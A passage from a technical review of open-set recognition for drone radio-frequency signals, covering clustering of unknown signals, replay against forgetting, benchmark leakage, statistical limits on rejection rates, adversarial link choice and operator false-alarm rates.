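The silhouette $S$ measures how much closer signals are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The Calinski-Harabasz index $CH$ divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. The Davies-Bouldin index $DB$ is low when clusters are narrow and far apart. $V$ is the share of the total variance the clusters explain.

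The system also applies the elbow method, which looks for the value of $k$ beyond which extra clusters reduce the spread within clusters only slightly. It uses that $k$ if the corresponding score is at least 90% of the best score, and otherwise uses the $k$ with the best score.

The table shows how much each index adds to the score.

| Index | K-means value | Adds to score | Gaussian mixture value | Adds to score |
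|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.444 | 0.178 | 0.388 | 0.155 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 1399.6 | 0.420 | 1222.7 | 0.367 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.947 | 0.103 | 1.234 | 0.090 |
| Explained variance | 0.698 | 0.070 | 0.702 | 0.070 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 0.770 | | 0.682 |

The Calinski-Harabasz index has a weight of 0.3 but supplies more than half of the K-means score because it has no upper limit. It also grows with the number of signals, so the balance between the indices depends on how many signals are in the buffer. For clusters of the same shape, its term would be about 4.2 with ten times as many signals, far outweighing the others, and about 0.04 with a tenth as many.

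These figures also give the approximate number of signals and clusters. If $V$ is the between-cluster share of the total variance, then

$$CH = \frac{V}{1-V}\cdot\frac{N-k}{k-1}.$$

Both columns are consistent with a total of about 3,640 signals, with seven clusters for K-means and eight for the Gaussian mixture. That total is plausible, since six types with about 600 images each would give 3,600.

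The score cannot be used to detect that a buffer contains only one new drone type, because it needs at least two clusters. The Calinski-Harabasz index divides by $k-1$, and the silhouette needs a second cluster for comparison. A single new type is probably the most common case in the field, and a deployed system would need a separate test for it.

### Split and mixed clusters

K-means split two of the six types. Type 19 was the largest group in two clusters, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its different operating modes. Type 22 was also spread over two clusters, probably because of differences in the radio channel or surroundings. For example, echoes from buildings can weaken some frequencies and change how the same video block looks.

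Types 19 and 22 appear in four clusters. If there were seven clusters in total, only three contained neither of them, so the other four types could not each have had their own cluster and at least one cluster must have mixed two types. A purity of 0.921 means that about 290 signals were in a cluster dominated by another type. That is roughly half of one type's signals, so part of type 22 may have joined another type's cluster.

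Purity does not penalise splitting one signal type across several clusters. If every signal had its own cluster, purity would be 1, although the clustering would be useless. The adjusted Rand index penalises both splitting a type and mixing types, because it measures whether pairs of signals that are together or apart in the clusters are also together or apart in the true types.

A larger problem is that the algorithm keeps only clusters that meet set limits on purity and size, and a deployed sensor lacks the true labels needed to calculate purity. The four indices in the composite score need no labels, but they measure only whether clusters are compact and well separated, so the two halves of type 19 could still score well.

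### Known signals in the buffer

The buffer also collects known signals that the system wrongly rejected. Liu and colleagues report no overall rejection rate, so it is hard to tell how many known signals reached the clustering stage.

In *From Identification to Discovery*, Hazan, Paryanti and Shlezinger (2026) tested how well a system rejects packets from new LoRa transmitters while accepting those from known ones. It rejected 490 of 500 packets from new devices and 41 of 1,000 from known devices, so known devices would make up about 8% of the buffer of rejected packets. New drones are usually rarer than the new devices were in this test. If the known devices had sent 50,000 packets, the same error rate would have put about 2,050 of them in the buffer, about four times the number from new devices.

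To reduce the effect of these errors, Hazan and colleagues use each signal's rejection score in the clustering. Signals far from every known device count several times, so they form dense clusters more easily. Borderline signals count less and may stay unassigned. In a Wi-Fi test with six new devices, this weighting increased the share of new-device signals later identified correctly from 40% to 90%. With seven new devices, the share rose only from 88% to 90.3%.

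Noise harmed clustering more than rejection. At an SNR of 12 dB, the AUROC was still above 0.97, but the system correctly identified only 66.2% of signals from newly registered devices. Without the weighting, it found no clusters at 8 dB. A sensor might therefore detect that a distant drone is new but be unable to group its signals reliably.

### Forgetting and replay

After clustering, the classifier has to learn the new types without losing the old ones. Training on new signals alone causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. The reason is visible in the cross-entropy loss. For a signal of class $y$, the loss changes with the logit of class $k$ by

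$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 if $k = y$ and 0 otherwise. If every training signal belongs to a new class, this value is positive for every old class. Each training step therefore pushes the old classes' logits down, and no signal pushes them back up.

Replay mixes some stored signals from the old classes into the new training data. Liu and colleagues used up to 60 signals from each new class and varied the number of stored signals per old class.

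| Stored signals per old type | Stored signals in total | Accuracy on old types | Accuracy on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 90 | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 180 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

This is a very large effect for 90 signals, but the test may have been easy. Liu and colleagues give the size of the training set without replay as (360, 512), which looks like 360 embeddings of 512 numbers each. If so, this step trained only a classifier on embeddings that already separated the old types well, and the encoder could not forget anything.

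The 360 signals also make up exactly six new types with 60 signals each, although K-means seems to have produced seven clusters. Either the filter removed one cluster or the training used the true types, so the 98% accuracy may not reflect the errors clustering would introduce in the field.

Replay was much less effective in a harder test. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a network on 54 radar waveforms in ten successive batches. After one pass through each batch, a network without protection scored an F1 of 0.4% over all waveforms, and one trained on all the data so far scored 69.8%. Replay with 5,120 stored samples, about 95 per waveform, scored 33.1%. The signals were often weak and the network had to adapt ten times, whereas Liu and colleagues added all six types in one update. Liu's group plans to test types that arrive one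 after another.

Liu and colleagues also suggest regularisation as a way to rely less on replay, but in results from Rabie and colleagues, methods that only penalise changes to important weights finished within 0.3 points of the unprotected network. Distillation, which penalises the network when its outputs drift from those it gave before the update, worked better as an addition to replay, raising the F1 score of one replay method by about 2.7 points.

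The three-sigma rule is also difficult to apply after an update, when the algorithm recomputes every type's mean, covariance matrix and rejection limit. Five stored signals vary in at most four directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. The system could keep the old matrices, but they would be valid only if the encoder had barely changed. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the system rejects further unknown drones after the update.

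### Adding a type without retraining the encoder

A classifier that assigns signals to the nearest class mean can avoid most of this. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) notes that adding a class requires only its mean and leaves the other means unchanged. Liu and colleagues' system already uses class means to reject signals, so it could add a new type directly from a cluster of rejected signals.

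Hazan and colleagues take a similar approach, keeping the encoder fixed and representing each device by several reference points. After their system registered five new LoRa devices, it correctly identified 81.8% of those devices' later packets. Accuracy on the ten original devices fell from 97.9% to 95.8%. The encoder had not changed, but some signals from the original devices now fell within the new devices' regions.

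Another option is to replay synthetic embeddings instead of stored signals. *Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents each aircraft transmitter with a Gaussian mixture of about 2 KB. When new transmitters arrive, the system draws artificial embeddings from the stored mixtures and trains the classifier on them alongside the new data. In tests that added 669 transmitters in stages, this method was more accurate than methods that kept 2,000 real examples.

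Jiang and colleagues first trained their encoder on 2,175 other transmitters, so it had probably learned features that also distinguish new ones. An encoder trained on 18 drone types is more likely to lack a feature needed to distinguish a new type, and it could not learn that feature if it were kept fixed.

### Learning from unlabelled signals

*Open-world Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Augmented Semi-supervised Learning* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by using unlabelled signals to train the encoder. The task was to recognise ten individual transmitters, five known and five new. The researchers had labels for about 2,300 signals, 10% of those from the known transmitters. The remaining 41,000 signals were unlabelled and came from all ten transmitters.

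The OpenRFI system first makes two altered versions of each signal and trains the encoder to place them close together. One alteration adds noise. The other cuts the signal into up to ten pieces and shuffles them, which scrambles the message but preserves the marks of the transmitter's hardware. OpenRFI then learns 50 reference points, merges them into ten groups and assigns each signal to the group it most resembles. The labelled signals link five of the groups to known transmitters. Another loss encourages signals that look new to spread over the groups instead of collapsing into a few.

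| Method | Accuracy on known transmitters | Accuracy on new transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on the pretrained features | 16.67% | 16.39% |
| ORCA | 9.47% | 25.30% |
| OpenNCD | 55.72% | 44.19% |
| OpenRFI | 85.55% | 63.58% |

ORCA and OpenNCD come from image recognition. K-means was little better than guessing at separating ten transmitters, although it worked well on the drone types in Liu and colleagues' test. The two results are not directly comparable, because drone types differ more than individual transmitters do and accuracy is a stricter measure than purity. But Liu and colleagues also trained their encoder with labels, and the contrast suggests that how well clustering works depends more on the encoder than on the choice between K-means and a Gaussian mixture.

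OpenRFI requires the total number of transmitters in advance, which a drone sensor would not have. Han and colleagues chose its confidence threshold by comparing the share of the new transmitters' signals that went into the right group, which ranged from 48% to 64% across the thresholds they tried. That comparison needs true labels, just as the purity filter does.

### How a wrong cluster becomes a permanent error

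In *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026) warn that early clustering errors can grow over successive updates if the system cannot revisit past data. Their tests use photographs, but the same could happen in the drone system.

If a cluster contains signals from two new drones, the system trains the classifier to give both the same label. It then stores some of the signals for replay, so every later update trains the classifier on the same error. The cluster's mean and covariance matrix cover both drones and perhaps the space between them, which makes the rejection limit too loose. The sensor accepts both drones as known, so their signals no longer enter the buffer where the system looks for new types. The algorithm also empties the buffer after clustering, so it cannot regroup the original signals.

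If clustering splits one drone type into two classes, an engineer can easily repair the mistake by giving both classes the same name. If rejected signals from a known drone form a cluster, the sensor may start reporting that drone as a new type. A pure cluster could also come from a wireless camera, which would then be added to the library as a drone.

Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, correct some of these errors before the system learns them. They fit a provisional Gaussian distribution to each new cluster, then reassign every signal to the best-fitting distribution among these and the stored ones for the old classes. Signals from known classes can then return to their own class. This would not separate two new drones that share a cluster, because the shared distribution would probably still fit both best. Xiong and colleagues instead give doubtful examples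 a temporary category until the network can place them more reliably.

### What human review would catch

A person reviewing the spectrograms of a merged cluster may notice two burst lengths or two hopping rhythms. A small sample is enough to reveal a large error. If a third of the signals in a cluster come from a second drone, ten randomly chosen signals will include at least one of them 98% of the time. If the share is 8%, ten signals will include at least one only 57% of the time, and 30 signals will about 92% of the time. Sampling 30 signals from each of seven clusters would require reviewing 210 signals instead of 3,640.

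The times and directions of signals would help correct other grouping errors. If one cluster's signals stop when another's begin, and both come from the same direction, they may belong to one drone that has changed flight mode. A router usually transmits from the same place for days, which would help distinguish it from a drone.

Reviewers may not be able to name a drone model from spectrograms alone, because two aircraft with the same modem can look identical. They could name the protocol, but would need a camera image, a captured aircraft or a decoded identification burst to name the model. Reviewers also need to decide which clusters matter. In *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), a person selects the classes of interest from the unknown objects and supplies training examples for them. A drone sensor should also keep the router clusters, labelled as background, or signals from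 the same routers would keep filling the buffer.

Engineers can correct a mistake after an update only if the original signals still exist. At 100 million samples a second and four bytes per sample, 3,640 slices of 3 ms take about 4.4 gigabytes, which a sensor could easily store. If a captured drone then showed that a label was wrong, engineers could split the bad cluster and retrain the classifier.

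## What the published tests measure

Most tests of open-set recognition on drone signals use a few public datasets, and DJI equipment dominates several of them. Researchers can only withhold drones that somebody has already recorded, so these datasets limit what a high rejection rate can show.

### The datasets

DroneRFa, the dataset that Gao and colleagues use, covers 24 types of equipment and a background class. Sixteen types are DJI aircraft, counting one self-assembled drone with DJI radio modules. The other eight are controllers or flight-control systems from makers such as Futaba, FrSky and Skydroid. Nine types flew outdoors, and 15 transmitted indoors, 5 metres from the receiver. Li and colleagues list flight distances of up to 150 metres for nine types, all made by DJI. These are probably the nine outdoor types. If so, DroneRFa contains no recording of another maker's equipment from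 more than 5 metres away.

Yu's DroneRFb-Spectra dataset covers the same seven brands as DroneRFa, and Liu and colleagues split it into 24 types, the same number as in DroneRFa. The two datasets may well contain the same drones. If they do, a good result on one does not independently confirm a good result on the other.

*DroneRFb-DIR* is instead meant for recognizing individual aircraft. It contains signals from three units of each of six DJI models, recorded in a city among Wi-Fi and Bluetooth traffic. Its makers' method, which uses no neural network, had recognition rates from 30% for the Mini 4 Pro to 69% for the Mini 3.

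Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a newer dataset, DRFF-R2, in *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking*. They recorded 26 DJI drones on several days with two receivers. In most of the recordings, the drone stays on one channel with frequency hopping switched off.

| Dataset | Contents | DJI share | Bands | Place and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
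| DroneRFa | 24 types, background | 16 of 24 | 915 MHz, 2.4 and 5.8 GHz | Nine types outdoors, 15 indoors at 5 m |
| DroneRFb-Spectra | 24 types of seven brands | Probably 16 of 24 | Three bands, probably the same | Urban |
| DroneRFb-DIR | 18 units of six models, background | All | 2.4 GHz | Urban, with and without line of sight |
| RFUAV | 37 types | At least 5 of 37 | 2.4 and 5.8 GHz, and 915 MHz according to Li and colleagues | Real-world settings at a range of SNRs |
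| DRFF-R2 | 26 units of eight models, background | All | 2.4 and 5.8 GHz | Outdoors 3–50 m away, and indoors with Wi-Fi |

*CageDroneRF* (Rostami, Faysal and colleagues, 2026), from Rowan University and the counter-drone company AeroDefense, presents a dataset of drone radio signals. According to *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, the dataset covers 23 drone models recorded both in a radio-shielded cage and in the open. It also has recordings of controllers, Wi-Fi interference and scenes without a drone. An engineer could use the Wi-Fi recordings to check how often a classifier mistakes Wi-Fi for an unknown drone.

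### Openness

Papers often describe the difficulty of an open-set test by its openness, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced. In its common form, for $K$ known classes and $U$ unknown ones, it is

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{2K + U}}.$$

Openness is 0 when there are no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. Gao and colleagues' test, with 20 known and five unknown classes, has an openness of $1 - \sqrt{40/45}$, or 5.7%. Liu and colleagues' test, with 18 known and six unknown types, has an openness of 7.4%. The test of GE-OSR, the system from *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference*, used four known and six unknown drones, which gives 24.4%.

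These openness values are low compared with what a sensor might encounter. If its library held 24 types and 100 others were in use, openness would be 43%.

Openness depends only on the ratio of unknown to known classes. GE-OSR's easiest test uses five drones of the same DJI model, four known and one unknown. It has the same 5.7% openness as Gao and colleagues' test, although the two tasks have little in common. Openness also doesn't account for how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, which mattered more than the number of unknown classes in Vaze and colleagues' image tests.

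### Which kind of unknown each study tests

The table sorts the main drone studies by the three kinds of unknown distinguished in the first section: new protocols, new models that use a known protocol, and new units of a known model. It also includes Wei and colleagues' test on communication signals, because the test's unknown class is clearly a new protocol.

| Study | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | What is new |
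|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 19 types, background | Phantom 3, Skydroid T10, VBar, two Futaba controllers | 5.7% | Models of known brands, and brands absent from training |
| Liu and colleagues | 18 types | Six types | 7.4% | Drone types |
| Li and colleagues | Probably 14 DJI types, background | A self-assembled drone with DJI modules | About 1.6% | The aircraft, with a known kind of radio |
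| Long and colleagues | Four units | Up to six units | Up to 24.4% | Units of one model |
| Wei and colleagues | Wi-Fi, LTE, Bluetooth | DSSS | 7.4% | The protocol, but no drones |

None of the drone studies tests new protocols in isolation. Gao and colleagues' test with two Futaba controllers comes closest, but the network had already learned from other makers' controllers what a link without video looks like. Li and colleagues' RFUAV test may include new protocols, but its results are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate.

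Gao and colleagues' results are inconsistent on whether close relatives of known drones are the hardest to reject. Open-RFNet did best on the Skydroid T10, a close relative of a known type, but three of the other networks they tested did worst on it.

### Slices of one recording in both training and test sets

Researchers cut long recordings into thousands of short slices. If they divide the slices at random, the training and test sets both contain neighbouring slices from the same flight, with the same echoes, the same background radio traffic and nearly the same signal strength. A network can then classify test slices correctly by recognising the recording, which would not help it identify the same drone at another site.

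Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured the overstatement on DroneRF, an older public dataset with three drones. Glüge and colleagues note that papers using DroneRF report accuracies close to 100%. After Shulman merged files from the same flight, only four independent recordings remained for each of two drones, and one each for the third drone and the background.

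Shulman trained a classifier to distinguish the two drones that had four recordings. When Shulman divided the slices at random between training and test sets, the F1 score, averaged over the two drones, was 0.74. When Shulman held out one whole recording at a time, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. A related analysis with grouped recordings gave 0.52, also close to guessing. The drone detection score barely changed, but this is not reassuring, because there was only one background recording and slices from it were in both the training and test sets.

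A simulation by Shulman shows how the effect grows. Each artificial signal had 20 features, only one of which differed between the two classes. That feature allowed at most about 65% accuracy on new recordings. In the other 19, each recording had a random offset unrelated to its class.

| Size of the offset, relative to noise within a recording | Accuracy, slices divided at random | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
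|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

Larger offsets improved results on the random split but worsened real performance, because the classifier relied on the offsets instead of the one useful feature.

The number of recordings also matters. A classifier can memorise them with a straight boundary if that boundary happens to put every recording on its correct side. For $N$ recordings with $p$ features, a theorem by Thomas Cover gives the probability of this as

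$$C(N,p) = 2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With 19 offset features, the probability that a straight boundary can separate recordings randomly labelled as two classes is 1 for 16 recordings, 86% for 32 and below 0.1% for 64. Shulman's random forest still scored 97.2% on randomly divided slices with 64 recordings because random forests, like neural networks, are not limited to straight boundaries.

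The problem also affects tests of whether a network rejects unknown drones. The known test slices would come from recordings used in training, and the unknown ones from other recordings. A network that had learned only the background of each recording could then accept the known slices and reject the unknown ones, and so appear to detect new drones. In the field, it would reject known drones at every new site. A simple check is to include new recordings of known drones in the test. If the system rejects them about as often as it rejects unknown drones, it has learned to recognise recordings rather than drones.

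### Which drone studies have this problem

Gao and colleagues cut the recordings into slices before dividing the data and do not say whether they kept each recording in one set, so a reader cannot tell whether their result is sound. The concern is smaller because four of the five unknown types seem to come from the same indoor setup as 11 of the known ones, so the network could not reject those four merely because of where they were recorded.

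Li and colleagues describe a more worrying procedure. They added noise to the recordings at 16 levels, from −15 to 15 dB SNR, and then split the samples 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. If they copied each recording at every level, as their description suggests, a typical test sample would have 12 copies in the training set that differed only in their noise. This could inflate the accuracy on known drones. It would also make the comparison with the unseen drone unfair, because that drone had no recordings in the training set.

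Long and colleagues may also have spread each recording session over the training and test sets.

Zheng and colleagues list among the limits of DRFF-R2 that the samples for a given drone and flight condition generally come from a single continuous recording, so even slices that do not overlap are not independent.

Zheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise 26 flight conditions from spectrograms of 1 ms clips, and it reached 96% accuracy. Some of these conditions differ only in whether the drone flies at 0–5 or 5–10 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, motion shifts a 5.745 GHz signal by at most about 190 Hz, while each row of the spectrograms covers 223 kHz, so the network could hardly have measured speed from them. It more likely recognised the recordings by their background or signal strength. Correcting for background noise changed the accuracy to 97%, and Zheng and colleagues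 concluded that the background still influences the result.

### Other choices that raise scores

Gao and colleagues used only indoor and short-range recordings, and Long and colleagues recorded indoors at about 20 metres. In flight tests by Li and colleagues, identification was 5.3% better at 20–40 metres and 3.5% better at 40–80 metres than at 80–150 metres. These differences are modest, but the flights went no farther than 150 metres, whereas the product in the DHS field trials located drones more than 4 kilometres away.

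Adding random noise to a clean recording is an easy way to imitate distance, and it allows a fair comparison at the same SNR. But it does not imitate echoes or bursts from other transmitters, both of which affect the signal from a drone behind a building. Li and colleagues' results were much worse without line of sight. The stated SNR can also be too high, because a recording made in a city already contains noise.

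*Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes a detector for video links of first-person-view (FPV) drones. Its developers made their own recordings because few public labelled datasets exist, and produced about 40,000 images by altering a relatively short capture. This suits their aim of building a detector quickly from limited data, but the number of images is a poor guide to how many independent signals the detector learned from.

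Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each report a single choice of unknown drone types, although five of DroneRFa's 24 types can be withheld in 42,504 ways. Some choices would be much harder than others, just as the results in Zhang and colleagues' modulation tests depended heavily on which modulation types were unknown.

Gao and colleagues do not say whether the unknown signals they used to choose OpenMax's tail size came from the same five types used in the test. If they did, the reported rejection rate is probably too high. Karunaratne and colleagues tuned one of their methods on the test set, whereas Wei and colleagues used one unknown protocol for tuning and another for testing.

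### From a laboratory to a lake shore

Glüge and colleagues (2024) provide an early example of testing a classifier outdoors, on signals from a different place. They recorded transmitters in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio echoes. They mixed the recordings with Gaussian noise or with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi traffic from a busy university building, at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB.

The slices were divided by class, apparently without regard to which recording they came from. Three of the six transmitter types had only 801 to 855 slices of 75 ms, or about a minute of signal per type. The simplest network reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on this laboratory test, and 100% for signals above −4 dB.

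The field test used a receiver on the shore of Lake Zurich and transmitters mounted on a pole at four points along a walkway, 110 to 670 metres away. The same network classified the signals live with 79.2% accuracy. With the antenna facing the transmitters, accuracy fell from 85.2% at 110 metres to 70.8% at 670 metres.

The drop from 93.2% to 79.2% probably understates the loss of accuracy in the field, because the laboratory average includes extremely weak signals on which the network did little better than guessing. Glüge and colleagues conclude that the field signals all had SNRs above −12 dB, and the laboratory networks did much better than their average at most SNRs above that level. A direct comparison would require the SNR of each field recording.

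The field test also shows what a closed-set classifier does with unexpected signals. When no test transmitter was on and the antenna faced the lake, the network correctly reported "noise" only 55% of the time and reported a drone the other 45%. With the antenna turned sideways, it was right 92% of the time. Glüge and colleagues suggest that somebody may have been flying a drone on the far side of the lake. If that drone was a type missing from the training data, any name the network gave it was wrong.

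Researchers have proposed adding an autoencoder to handle unknown drones. This is a network that learns to compress and restore familiar signals but restores unfamiliar ones poorly. They also warn that an unfamiliar signal may fall into their large, spread-out noise cluster, in which case the operator would get no alert.

### Newer tests across days, sites and receivers

Several later datasets make such tests easier. *From Lab to Field Trials* introduced LowSNR_DroneRF, which contains weak signals recorded in a laboratory and outdoors. DRFF-R2 labels each file with its recording day and receiver, so an engineer can train on one receiver and test on the other. Zheng and colleagues did not report such a test in their flight-condition experiment, which splits the data 6:2:2.

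Gao et al., Li et al. and Long et al. do not describe any open-set test in which training and test signals came from different sites or receivers. Li et al. used three datasets from different recording campaigns but do not report training on one and testing on another.

The clearest evidence that a detector's tuning can fail under new conditions comes from outside drone research. In Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's base-station tests, a change of day alone made one tuned detector worse than guessing. A drone sensor tuned at one site could have the same problem at another.

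### Why no set of test drones guarantees rejection of the next one

A rejection method has to accept some range of signals, or it would reject every known drone. It will also accept any new drone that transmits within that range. For example, a classifier that relies only on burst width cannot reject a new drone whose bursts are as wide as those of a known drone such as the Mini 3 Pro. It could make this mistake even after rejecting every unknown drone in its test, because a test cannot include drones that have not been built yet.

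In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that train only on known classes but must also reject inputs from outside them. They proved that if nothing restricts what the unknown inputs may look like, no algorithm can be relied on to approach the best available classifier in every case, even with unlimited training data. They also identified restricted settings in which learning is possible. For drone sensors, any guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about future protocols, for instance that they will differ from known ones in burst width or timing.

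A test can still support a statistical estimate if the test drones are a random sample of the drones that will appear later. Suppose a system rejects all $m$ unknown types in a test. The largest share of future types that could still get through, with 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

If a system rejects every unknown drone type in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across types is 45% for five types, as in Gao and colleagues' test, and 39% for six. To lower the limit to 5%, it would have to reject 59 types without a failure, more than any dataset in the table above contains.

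A large number of slices can make a result look much more certain than it is. Gao and colleagues' 96.08% comes from about 1,250 unknown slices, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points if the slices are treated as independent. But the slices come from only five types, with rejection rates from 90.0% to 98.8%. Treating each type as one observation gives a margin of about 4.3 points. Even that is rough, because there are only five observations and the VBar's rate is far below the others.

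### An opponent's choice of link

In war, an opponent can try several drone links and keep the ones that get through, so new links are not a random sample. If a sensor misses one link in ten, its average rejection rate is 90%, but an opponent who finds that link can use it for every drone. The lowest rejection rate among the available links then matters more than the average.

Gao and colleagues' results for each type allow a rough comparison. The table shows the share of unknown signals that each network accepted as known, both averaged over the five unknown types and for the type accepted most often.

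| Network | Accepted, average of five types | Accepted, most successful type | Most successful type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RFNet | 3.9% | 10.0% | VBar |
| Plain ResNet | 8.7% | 12.8% | Skydroid T10 |
| ResNet with contrastive loss | 9.5% | 18.8% | Skydroid T10 |
| Transformer without contrastive loss | 12.4% | 20.8% | VBar |
| S3R | 0.8% | 2.4% | Futaba T6IZ |
| UIOS | 6.1% | 12.0% | Skydroid T10 |

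An opponent who could choose among only these five links would get signals accepted at 1.5 to 3 times the average rate. S3R still does best, but it also rejects more known drones. The best link for the opponent differs between networks, so the opponent would have to learn something about the sensor first, perhaps by capturing one or noticing which drones return.

A real opponent also has more options than any of these tests include. The Shahed's Chinese-made modem and the Molniya's newer video link use frequencies that no dataset in the first table covers. Rejection rates measured on those datasets do not apply to a receiver that does not cover those frequencies.

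Even within the usual bands, an opponent can choose an inexpensive controller that a dataset leaves out. DroneRFa's class list, for example, does not include the kind of ExpressLRS controller that Dudarek recorded. Because ExpressLRS is open source, its users can also change how the link transmits. An opponent could also imitate ordinary Wi-Fi, or a drone that the defender flies, so that the system labels the signal as a known type instead of "unknown".

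A test closer to these conditions would let a separate team choose and adjust the drone's radio link after seeing the classifier's outputs, and would count the attempts the team needed to get a drone accepted as known.

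## From an unknown flag to an operator's decision

The usefulness of an "unknown" flag depends on how many harmless signals also receive it and on what the operator can check before responding.

### Showing signals that match nothing

DroneShield's article *RfAI-3* contrasts the software mentioned in the first section with sensors that search only a catalogue of signatures and miss any drone not in it. Earlier versions of the software, which Military Aerospace dates to 2018 and 2023, relied on such a catalogue.

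RfAI-3 reverses the order, first detecting whatever emissions are present and then comparing each one with the library. According to the company's announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems Daily, the software ranks unmatched emissions against the rest of the spectrum and displays them to the operator. The signature it creates for an unmatched emission can also serve as a reference later, so a sensor could recognise an unknown drone or router when it detects it again, even if no one has identified it yet.

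DroneShield's own article contradicts its claim that this leaves adversaries "no exploitable gap". The software covers frequencies only up to 7.2 GHz, so it would miss a link above that, and the company concedes that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable are a genuine challenge. It calls them a small part of the threat, which is hard to reconcile with Vivdych's figure of 70% for the drones of Ukraine's National Guard, although that is only one force. The article's comparison table also lists unknown emitters as invisible to the second version, but the text says that version flags unusual radio behaviour.

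Neither that article nor the DroneShield product page gives a rejection rate for unknown signals or a rate of false flags. They also don't explain how the sensor monitors such a wide range continuously. Digitising everything below 7.2 GHz at once would take 72 receivers that each cover 100 MHz. A sensor with fewer receivers would have to skip some bands or sweep across the range, and a sweeping receiver can miss short bursts.

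In October 2026 DroneShield brought part of this approach to equipment already in the field. *DroneShield update boosts counter-drone detection & tracking* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a software update for more than 4,200 devices. The company's RfRecon sensing system can now flag signals that behave like a drone's but are missing from the library, and send them to a dashboard for an operator to review.

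The case for such systems rests on how fast new drones appear. DroneShield reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved 413 new unmanned aircraft systems in the first half of 2026, or about 2.3 a day. If each used a new radio link and engineers took two weeks to add it to a library, about 32 links would be missing at any time. The real number is probably much lower, because many new airframes carry radios that are already in use. These are also Ukrainian drones, so an "unknown" flag on a Ukrainian sensor could easily mean a friendly aircraft.

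On an operator's screen, "unknown" can also describe a drone's affiliation rather than its signal type. DroneShield (2026) announced that its software can label drones friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, using serial numbers and Remote ID, the identification that many drones broadcast. A DJI drone with a familiar protocol but an unlisted serial number could be "unknown" in this sense, even though a classifier would recognise its type. The operator needs to see which meaning applies.

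### How many flags are false

Suppose a sensor receives 1,000 emissions an hour, and one of them comes from a drone type absent from training. A classifier with an unknown rejection rate of 95% has a 95% chance of flagging that emission. If it also wrongly flags 5% of known signals, it will flag about 50 of the other 999 emissions. Over many hours, that averages about 53 false flags for each true one.

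In general, if a share $\pi$ of emissions comes from unseen drones, $r$ is the unknown rejection rate and $f$ is the share of other emissions that the classifier flags, the probability that a flag is real is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this example, the share of flags that are real is 0.95/50.9, or 1.9%. Raising the unknown rejection rate to 100% would only cut the ratio from 53 false flags per true one to 50. Lowering the false-flag rate to 1% would cut it to about 11. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one known signal in 1,050. The common practice of accepting 95% of known signals fixes the false-flag rate at 5% before the sensor reaches the field.

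The same classifier is far more useful during an attack. If 50 of the 1,000 emissions came from unseen drones, it would flag about 48 of them and about 48 other emissions, so about half of its flags would be correct.

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier's library includes every harmless device. If ten of the 1,000 emissions instead came from new harmless devices, such as a neighbour's wireless camera, "unknown" would be the correct label for them too. The classifier would then raise about ten flags for harmless devices for each drone flag, even if it never wrongly flagged a known signal. Fixing this requires a separate drone test or new background entries in the library, because a better rejection threshold would not help.

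Requiring several flags in a row reduces random errors. If errors were independent, 0.0125% of known signals and 86% of unseen drones would be flagged three times in a row. The ratio would fall to about one false flag for every seven true ones. But a router that looks unfamiliar in one slice is likely to look unfamiliar in the next, so the real gain would be smaller. A drone that transmits only briefly may also stop before it is flagged three times.

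### A controller without a drone

Even a correctly recognised drone signal can lead to a false alarm if it comes from a controller whose aircraft is switched off. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, by Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, measured how often this happens. They recorded a DJI Phantom 3 4K, a Hubsan H501S and a DJI Mavic Mini indoors. In each of 20 rounds, they scanned the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands with no drone equipment on, with only a controller on, and with a controller linked to its aircraft. This gave 20 background, 60 controller-only and 60 linked scans.

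The detector measures the average power in each of several 10 MHz steps across the bands. For each step, it compares how likely that power would be with and without a linked drone, then adds the evidence into a single score. The team tested it on each of the 20 rounds after training it on the other 19.

They first left the controller-only scans out of training, as in a test against background alone. The detector confirmed a linked drone in 59 of the 60 linked scans and in none of the background scans, for a balanced accuracy of 0.992. It then falsely confirmed a linked drone in 30 of the 60 controller-only scans. The detector had learned to distinguish a band with a strong signal from one without, and a controller alone can supply that signal, so the high score did not reveal the problem.

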